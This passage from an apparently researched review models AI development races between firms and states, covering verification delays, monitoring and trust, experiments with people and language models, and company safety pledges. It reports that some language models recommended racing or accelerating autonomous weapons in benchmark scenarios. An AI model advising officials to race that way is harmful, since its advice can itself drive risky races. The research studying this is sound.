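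| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If one unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | any | any |

These limits look generous only because events in the example happen slowly. If they happened ten times as fast, the limit at a hazard of 0.6 would be about a month.

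Verification therefore matters between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, both firms prefer a joint race, so verification is of no use to them. Above 1.0, a firm is willing to pace regardless of what it can see. In between, a lag beyond the limit creates a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by racing even if its rival paces. Firms that would have kept an agreement under good monitoring then have a reason to cheat, and assurances won't help until the lag is shortened.

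A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, even at hazards above 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here than in their main theorem, one that doesn't require a firm's plan to be its best choice in positions the firms never reach. Verification makes it possible for the firms to keep an agreement to hold back, but doesn't ensure that they reach one.

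Other policies can make up for slow verification. At a hazard of 0.6, raising the speed of safety research, *g*, from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the longest lag from 0.09 to 0.28, or from ten months to nearly three years. Lowering α and β by 0.5 each, which reduces the reward for a lead, extends it to 0.20. Patience also helps, although it did not affect the boundaries when the hazard was constant. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 extends the longest lag from 0.61 to 0.98.

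The assumption that hidden systems are harmless probably makes cheating look better than it is. If a system could cause a disaster during testing, a developer that cheated would face that risk before earning anything from the system.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop permanently instead of choosing speeds. The paper also examines a version in which news of a stop arrives at random, at an average rate ω, so the mean delay is 1/ω.

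In their example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α = 0.5 with its own progress and fall at a rate of β = 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard λ is 1 and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. If both firms stop now, each gets 10 times its current rate of profit. If both race until disaster, each gets 1.18 times that rate. A firm that stops while its rival keeps racing regardless gets 0.74 times that rate.

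Suppose a firm expects its rival to race until it hears that the firm has stopped, and then to stop too. Stopping first is better than racing forever when

ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. Below this rate, endless racing is an equilibrium, and so is an agreed joint stop. Above it, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

At a rate of 1/15, the news takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while a disaster takes only one to occur, so the rival has about a 6 per cent chance of hearing in time. The firm stops anyway because it would lose only 0.44 if the rival didn't respond and would gain nearly 9 if the rival responded quickly. The rate needed for the firm to stop rises to 1/7 if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, and to 1/3 if the discount rate is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

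In this example, poor monitoring restores the racing equilibrium because a firm's stop may go unnoticed. The hazard is greater than the gain from going on alone, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop as well and has no lasting temptation to cheat. In the model with a safety threshold, poor monitoring instead tempts firms to cheat, which removes the pacing equilibrium.

Even with good monitoring, each firm would prefer the other to stop first. If the mean delay is 0.1, stopping first is worth 8.9 and stopping second is worth 9.5. But each unit of time in which both continue lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so a firm gains by continuing only if its rival is likely to stop within about 0.1 units. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when monitoring is fast enough, the average amount by which firms overshoot the upper bound on the technology shrinks roughly in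 proportion to the delay.

### Rivals that might never stop

A firm can learn from monitoring what its rival has done, but it also needs some idea of what the rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh model this uncertainty by supposing that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is willing to stop, where odds of 0.09, for example, mean a probability of about 8 per cent.

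Two firms that are willing to stop can both do so on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an agreed date, each is tempted to race on until it has news that the other has stopped. Faster news means that a firm loses less by waiting for this confirmation, so an agreed stop requires more trust. But it also lets a willing rival respond sooner, so stopping first requires less trust.

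This produces three zones of trust, as long as an agreed stop requires less trust than stopping first:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, an agreed stop and an endless race are both equilibria.
- With high trust, an agreed stop is an equilibrium, and there is a limit on how likely two willing firms are to race forever.

When trust is high, the limit on the probability that two willing firms race forever is the square of the odds needed for stopping first, divided by the square of the actual odds. With a detection rate of 1.79, a firm needs odds of 0.09 to stop first. If two willing firms each think the other is as likely to stop as not, the actual odds are 1, and the probability that they race forever is less than 1 per cent.

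Better monitoring can move firms into a worse zone. The table shows what happens in the example at odds of 0.09.

| Detection rate | Mean delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.43 | 4 to 2.3 | an agreed stop or an endless race |
| 0.43 to 1.79 | 2.3 to 0.56 | only an endless race |
| above 1.79 | below 0.56 | stopping first is worthwhile |

Improving the detection rate from 0.3 to 1 would therefore remove the agreed stop without replacing it. Even in the bottom row, two willing firms may fail to stop. As detection becomes instant, the limit on the probability that they race forever falls only to about 30 per cent.

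In the example, this harm occurs only if each firm thinks there is a 7 to 12 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Above 12 per cent, faster monitoring only helps, and below 5 per cent, no monitoring is fast enough to help. Such low trust can be enough because a disaster is close and a joint stop is worth so much. If the discount rate is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the harmful range is 22 to 36 per cent, and American and Chinese developers could easily put each other's willingness to stop in that range.

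The warning applies mainly to steps that a developer can't reverse, such as dismantling a data centre. A firm would risk much less by stopping if it could resume work after finding that its rival was still racing. The parties can also remove the option of waiting, for example by having inspectors confirm that both firms are ready and then halt both at the same moment.

### Knowing how far a rival has got

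*Racing to the precipice* contains the best-known result against openness. In its model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ.

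| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Keeping teams ignorant of all capabilities, including their own, is never the worse option. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how widely capabilities vary. The cut also makes its system more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When μ is large, the extra chance of winning is too small to be worth the danger.

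A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winning system is dangerous only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. Doubling the range of capabilities makes it about half as likely that the teams are close but only a quarter as likely that both are weak, so making capabilities public becomes relatively more dangerous as the range grows. When the range is small and enmity is moderate, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, because a weak team that can see its rival is well ahead no longer gains by taking risks.

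Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more when capability and enmity are low and keep their knowledge secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements require. Their model doesn't include agreements, so it doesn't show whether this harm outweighs the benefits of secrecy.

The result also depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model the chance that state 1 wins is

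exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is each state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows the higher score wins more reliably. They find that knowing both capabilities is less risky than knowing only one's own, except when decisiveness is high.

In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges up to 1.44, the order reverses at an *m* of 6. At that value, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 per cent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95 per cent. Luck strengthens the case for publicity because it weakens the motive for cutting corners in a close race. When two states are level, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points at an *m* of 6, but by only half a point at an *m* of 2, where luck matters more. Even without luck, publicity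 may add little risk. At the values in the illustration, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with either kind of knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, for instance because both states run dangerous tests during the race. This makes each state less careful, since its rival shares the benefit of its caution. If both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes 45 per cent fewer precautions than when only the winner's matter, unless it already had more than enough reason to take every precaution.

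In both papers, the teams or states choose their precautions once, with no promise to keep and no way to respond to a breach. They can use knowledge of a rival only to compete, so neither paper shows that verifying an agreement is dangerous. When rivals are close in progress, teams that can only compete race to cut precautions, but firms that can coordinate their pace find it easier to agree, because the leader has less of a lead to give up.

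Monitors could report whether a developer is within an agreed limit without publishing its capability. *Racing to Ruin* models news of this kind, which reveals that a firm has stopped but not when. However, information about compliance can't always be separated from information about capability. Rivals who learn that a company has passed the limit also learn that it may be ahead of them.

### Misjudged rivals

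Developers often act on mistaken beliefs about each other. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building one. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

They illustrate their model with four other cases. In each, one side was behind or believed it was, and the table shows how much risk they think that side took.

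| | Rival is close | Rival is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low | Missile race of the 1950s: high |
| **Capabilities are public** | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would give up, but they sped up. By 1961 the Americans knew they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims.

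The Soviet Union proved its abilities in space when it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Until then, President Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got.

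The four cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because they were chosen to fill its four cells. The boast and the satellite came from the same government in the same month, so the American responses to them are hard to separate. Mistaken belief alone doesn't explain the missile race, because the United States had corrected its mistake by 1961 yet had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Either the false alarm started a race that continued without it, or the Americans wanted a large lead for its own sake.

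### Talk of a race

Leaders and journalists can also draw attention to a race without revealing anything new about a rival. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an AI race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warn of corner-cutting on safety and a greater danger of conflict, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They also acknowledge that talk of a race reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI.

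The models of information above have no variable for how prominent a race is, but it could enter the worked example at the beginning in two places. One is a developer's expectation of its rival, which talk of a race might change. With no fine and no concern about relative standing (ρ = 0), a developer paces if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above two-thirds. If headlines about the rival's ambitions lower its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, it starts to race. Reliable evidence that the rival is pacing would lead it to pace again.

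Talk of a race might instead make developers care more about winning. If it raises ρ from 0 to 0.1, a developer needs to be 85 per cent sure that its rival will pace before it does the same, so one that is still only 70 per cent sure will race. If ρ rises above 1/6, the developer races even if it is certain that the rival will pace, so no inspection can get it to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to take this effect seriously. It found that people's unsafe choices were more closely related to their position in the race than to the level of risk.

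Confidence that a technology is feasible can also intensify a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4 per cent of national income. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, which increases the risk in most of their results. Announcements that the path to superintelligence is now clear could therefore speed up a race even if they did not reveal who was ahead.

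### What verification can observe

A developer can respond to a breach only after someone notices it and tells them. The delay is the time between checks plus the time needed to analyse and report the results. Each verification method detects different things.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What mainly sets the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on computing power | declared chips, electricity use and large training runs | undeclared chips and better training methods | the interval between reports |
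| Checks built into chips | how much work a chip has done, and perhaps what kind | chips without the check, and tampering | how often the chip reports |
| Inspections | equipment and records at a site | undeclared sites, and work between visits | the interval between visits |
| Resident evaluators | unreleased models and research plans | anything the company keeps from them | how soon they may report |

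The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter delay helps. In the example with *g* = 0.5, firms that see each other perfectly can pace themselves at hazards above 0.5, and a delay raises this minimum.

| Delay before rivals know | Minimum hazard if one unit of time is ten years | Minimum hazard if one unit is a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Three months | 0.53 | 0.74 |
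| One year | 0.61 | 0.96 |

If the technology moves slowly, annual inspections work nearly as well as monthly ones. If it moves ten times as fast, annual inspections sustain an agreement only when the hazard is so high that the firms hardly need one, and almost half of the coexistence region is lost with quarterly reports. Verification that is frequent enough today may therefore become too infrequent as AI research speeds up.

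Fudenberg and Koh recommend resident evaluators because they can see a system before its release. Their example is METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally, covered February and March 2026 and appeared on 19 May, so readers learned of events between seven weeks and three and a half months after they happened. The report did not assess whether companies were keeping to a speed limit, and evaluators could presumably report a breach much sooner. But a resident evaluator shortens the delay only if the company lets it tell rivals promptly. If it must wait for the company's approval, rivals may learn of a breach no sooner than they would from a quarterly report.

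Surprise inspections can be less frequent than scheduled ones and still deter cheating. A firm that knows the schedule can start cheating the day after a visit and go undetected until the next one, whereas a surprise visit might come the next day. By the same formula, scheduled visits at a hazard of 0.9 must be no more than 0.61 units apart, but surprise visits can be 1.38 units apart on average. At a hazard of 0.6 the difference almost disappears (0.088 units for scheduled visits and 0.096 for surprise visits), because even a brief period of undetected racing then makes cheating worthwhile.

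More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 5 per cent with annual checks and 45 per cent with monthly checks. Under a trigger strategy that allows no return to cooperation, one false alarm is enough to start a permanent race. A second check before anyone retaliates would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would add to the lag.

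Limits on computing power are easier to verify than limits on research. A large data centre needs many chips and a lot of electricity, while a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' notes. Resident evaluators might learn of such a method, but only in a company that has admitted them. Verification between two states would be harder, because each would have to rule out secret projects that inspectors don't know about.

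## Experiments with people and with language models

Most of the models so far assume that developers know their payoffs and choose the best response to what they expect a rival to do. Experiments can test whether anyone behaves that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, whose evolutionary models appeared earlier, paid members of the public to race against each other in pairs. Other researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same race and similar dilemmas.

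The experiment with people varied only the risk that racers themselves face. The tests with language models also covered fines, contracts and mediation, but only by adding sentences to a written scenario.

### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and had them play in pairs, as two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and positions. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth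 £2, and players who were level split the prize.

The winner could still lose everything it had earned. If it had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group. If it had chosen Unsafe half the time, the chance was half as high. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

The table gives the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round.

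| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | both Unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | both Safe, or both Unsafe |

For such players, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent, and for both to choose Safe when it is above 92.1 per cent. Between these values, both equilibria exist. The 60 and 90 per cent groups are both in this range, but near opposite ends. At 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe only if it thinks there is at least a 68 per cent chance that its rival will too, whereas at 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

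Leaving out the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, although it should have been far rarer in the 90 per cent group if people reasoned like this. Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered this comparison before collecting the data, so they did not pick it afterwards from many possible ones. Their figures are hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about six percentage points. They also measured each participant's attitude to risk beforehand, by having them choose one of six gambles, but this did not predict who played Unsafe.

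One possible reason is that a player didn't have to choose Unsafe in every round to win. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player can expect about 103 points in the 60 per cent group and 99 in the 90 per cent group, compared with 59 for staying Safe, so the incentive to play Unsafe once was almost the same in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han note that always playing Safe stops being an equilibrium once players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during a race.

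A regulator could have the same problem with a penalty that grows with the amount of safety work a developer skips. In a close race for a large prize, skipping a little may be enough to win, and the penalty for that is small.

Participants in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

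### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their planned comparisons found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants tended to choose Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it. In the two most detailed regressions, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.64 or 0.61, depending on whether the regression includes the participant's own first move. With either coefficient, a participant who has just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

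The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the study's title puts it first. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect this large if there were none, is 0.048 in the regression that includes the first move and 0.113 in the one that doesn't. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

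The direction of the effect also depends on what has just happened. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to play it again. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position across all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. This may be partly because playing Unsafe is how players get ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start.

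The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people match a rival's moves than to the idea that they panic when they fall behind. Matching fits a fear-of-missing-out race, in which a rival's Unsafe move is a reason to expect more of them, but it also fits retaliation, or imitation by people who aren't sure what to do. The 10 per cent group could help separate these explanations, because a player there who sticks to one move does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. A participant reasoning about expectations would therefore not need to watch the rival, while one who was retaliating would. But the regressions estimate a single response for all three groups.

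The matching result also needs some caution. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient on the rival's last move is only 0.28 (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent matching may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks. However, other research supports the result, as people have often been found to copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

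If people do match their rivals, seeing a rival's moves can encourage either restraint or shortcuts, depending on what the rival does. All the participants could see their rival's moves, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful without that information.

### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, across the same three levels of risk. Before each move, it received a description of the round, the maximum risk, and both companies' progress and previous choices.

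The table shows how often the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which piece of information best predicted their choices after the first round. A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | rival's last move |
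| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | level of risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move accounted for only 7 per cent of the predictive power in the model's data, compared with 48 per cent in the human data. Evidence that a rival was holding back might therefore persuade many people to hold back as well, but have no effect on a model that chooses Unsafe about as often as they do.

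Claude Opus 5 also played differently from people. It chose Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when it was 90 per cent. This is close to the best strategy, given the payoffs, for players who never change course, but far from the human results. An experimenter who tested a larger penalty on this model would probably overestimate the penalty's effect on people.

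Small changes in the prompt affected the models' play more than most features of the race did. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, at six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models they tested this way, two of which are not in the table. Among people, attitude to risk, measured before the race, had almost no connection with how they played. A model told to be bold is following an instruction, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a bold executive would do.

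It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined this closely only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Larger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves is not enough to show that they understand the game.

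Two of the models also played in races of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model showed the steady decline in safety that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict as rivals are added. But adding companies also changed the payoffs for each choice in a round, so these races don't isolate the effect of competition.

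In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. With an executive described as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the same mechanical effect that complicates the human data.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts as stories

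The race experiments used a single set of rules. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared different games directly by asking 15 language models what one side should do in 1,535 written scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from an MIT catalogue of AI risks, fitting each one to a particular game.

In one prisoner's dilemma, the head of machine learning at an AI company must either delay a system that will run power grids to finish making it safe, or rush it out to beat a competitor. In another, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating deployment.

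Cobben and colleagues presented each side of the story to each model separately and counted how often the two answers together produced the best total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, this happens when both sides cooperate.

| Model | Both cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas | Both cooperate in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
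| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

Only a few models respond as theory predicts to the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in the first and cooperates in the second. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. In 42 per cent of the stag hunts, GPT-5.2 chose the option that is safer but less rewarding for both sides, which is the game's equivalent of developers racing for fear of missing out.

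The scenarios can't show which game AI companies are playing, because the researchers chose the game before GPT-5.1 wrote each story. When they matched the catalogue's risks to six games, each risk involving several parties fitted three of them on average. An outsider reading about a real race faces much the same ambiguity.

Wording mattered as much in the prisoner's dilemmas as in the race. When Cobben and colleagues presented the dilemmas as stories, both sides defected 32 per cent of the time on average. When they removed the story and showed only the payoffs, that rose to 91 per cent. Adding numerical payoffs to the story also raised mutual defection, but by less. An official who pastes a payoff table into a chatbot could therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the situation in words.

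Whether a cooperative model achieves joint cooperation also depends on its partner. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of joint cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas fell by 44 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues matched each model's answers with those of the other models. The models didn't know whom they were facing, so the result covers only what happens before either side can respond to the other.

### Contracts, fines and mediators in a prompt

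Cobben and colleagues then added a policy measure to the scenarios and asked six of the models again. They tried five measures, each in four wordings. In theory, the measures should have different effects in the two games if each side cares only about its own payoff and believes what it reads.

| What each side is told | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| The other side says it will cooperate | still defects | cooperates |
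| A contract binds the other side to cooperate | still defects | cooperates |
| Both sides will pay a penalty if they defect | cooperates if the penalty is large enough | cooperates if the penalty is large enough |
| The other side will pay it to cooperate | cooperates if the payment is large enough | cooperates if the payment is large enough |
| A respected mediator advises it to cooperate | still defects | cooperates if it expects the other side to follow the same advice |

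Without any measure, the models reached the best joint outcome in 62 per cent of all scenarios. Every measure raised that share, but contracts added only 3 percentage points while the mediator added 31.

The mediator's success doesn't fit the table. Almost a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, so an overall result of about 93 per cent is possible only if the models cooperated in more than three quarters of those dilemmas. The mediator offers no money and threatens no penalty. It tells the model which option to choose and says that this option best balances the organization's interests with stability. The models were probably following a respected expert's suggestion, as they are trained to be helpful and take guidance. A government that expects to lose a war by holding back would not comply so readily.

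In Chicken, collisions rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. When speeds are strategic substitutes, a rival can take advantage of a one-sided promise in this way. But real contracts would not have produced these collisions, because each side read that the other was legally bound to swerve, and if both contracts had been in force, neither could have gone straight.

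The penalty prompts mention "substantial" costs without giving a figure, so they can't test the prediction that a fine must reach one level to make pacing possible and a higher level to make racing impossible. Cobben and colleagues report that models chose equilibria slightly less often under penalties and payments, and interpret this as the models' willingness to cooperate against their own interests. But they used the original payoffs to decide which choices were equilibria. If a penalty is large enough, cooperating becomes the equilibrium, and a model that cooperates is only responding to its incentives.

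### Volunteers, chatbots and companies

Each participant in the race experiment with people could earn a bonus of at most £5 and had to decide alone, without talking to the rival. Only the winner lost anything in a disaster. An AI company has far more at stake, employs people to work out its best choices, and can talk to its rivals, sue them or buy their shares. Its mistakes may also harm everyone else. These differences could have opposing effects. A company might respond to a larger penalty that volunteers ignored, since its lawyers would notice the change, or it might ignore the penalty because the prize is so much larger.

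The size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in the industry. They are more useful for testing whether a mechanism works at all under favourable conditions. If people who can see every move of an identical rival still fail to coordinate on restraint, that is some evidence against a theory that relies on visibility alone. A state differs from a volunteer even more than a company does, because several officials and agencies share its decisions and none of them receives the whole payoff.

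Language models are cheap enough for researchers to test hundreds of combinations of rules, which helps them choose what to try on people. But the results soon go out of date. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew those models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests on them. Experiments with models are most informative when they study the models themselves rather than use them as substitutes for people. If ministers and executives ask a model whether to race, its tendency to recommend racing is a cause of races, and the benchmark measures that tendency directly.

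### Policies the race could test

Earlier experiments offer some support for sharing prizes. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize research on contests and tournaments in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, and when they had little chance of winning. They add that the results depend on the details of the contest, the players' relative standing and gender. In an AI race, a risky choice also speeds up progress over many rounds, but in most of these experiments it did not.

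The race used by Fernández Domingos and Han could test prize sharing and fines more directly. For players who never change course, joint Unsafe play stops being an equilibrium at a maximum risk of 60 per cent if the loser receives more than 22 of the 100 points, even when the winner suffers a setback. A fine of 22 points on an Unsafe player has the same effect. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, even an equal split of the prize leaves joint Unsafe play as the only equilibrium, because Unsafe players also earn more in every round. A fine would need to reach about 50 points to make joint Safe play possible, and 56 to rule out joint Unsafe play.

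Deterring a single Unsafe move takes stronger measures. In a nine-round race at 60 per cent risk, a player whose rival always chooses Safe gains about 44 points by choosing Unsafe once. Offsetting this gain would require a fine of about 44 points for even one Unsafe move, or a loser's share of about 47 points, nearly half the prize.

The gap between 22 and 44 points would also help to explain why people behaved the same way at 60 and 90 per cent risk. If an experimenter deducted 30 points from anyone who chose Unsafe at least once, players who had been choosing Unsafe in every round because they expected their rivals to do the same should switch to Safe. Players who wanted to choose Unsafe once to get ahead of a careful rival should still do so.

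## The record of companies: pledges, pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training their models. Unlike the volunteers in the race experiment, these companies had billions of dollars at stake. But nobody chose at random which of them would pause, so their record is better evidence of what commitments look like in practice than of what effect they have. A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival can see whether the company is keeping it and has reason to think that breaking it would harm the company.

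### Promises with a way out

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the White House voluntary commitments, such as testing their systems before release with some help from independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Neither set of promises carried a penalty. Each company also chose its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so it could comply by setting them high.

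Some companies' policies make exceptions for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception.

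The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Tan's model, in which a state gains little safety by holding back if its rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway. The clauses could support restraint if they worked like a trigger strategy, because a company that wanted its rivals to stay careful would then have to stay careful itself. But they only permit the company to relax its safeguards, and one careless developer is enough to let all the others relax theirs. Suppose a company has four rivals and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe system in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent.

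Anthropic's policy had also promised a pause if the company's safeguards were inadequate for its next models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic needed nobody's consent for this change and faced no penalty for it, but rivals could see it immediately because the policy is public.

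Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports the new rule, because in it only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a promise that depends on a significant lead would seldom apply.

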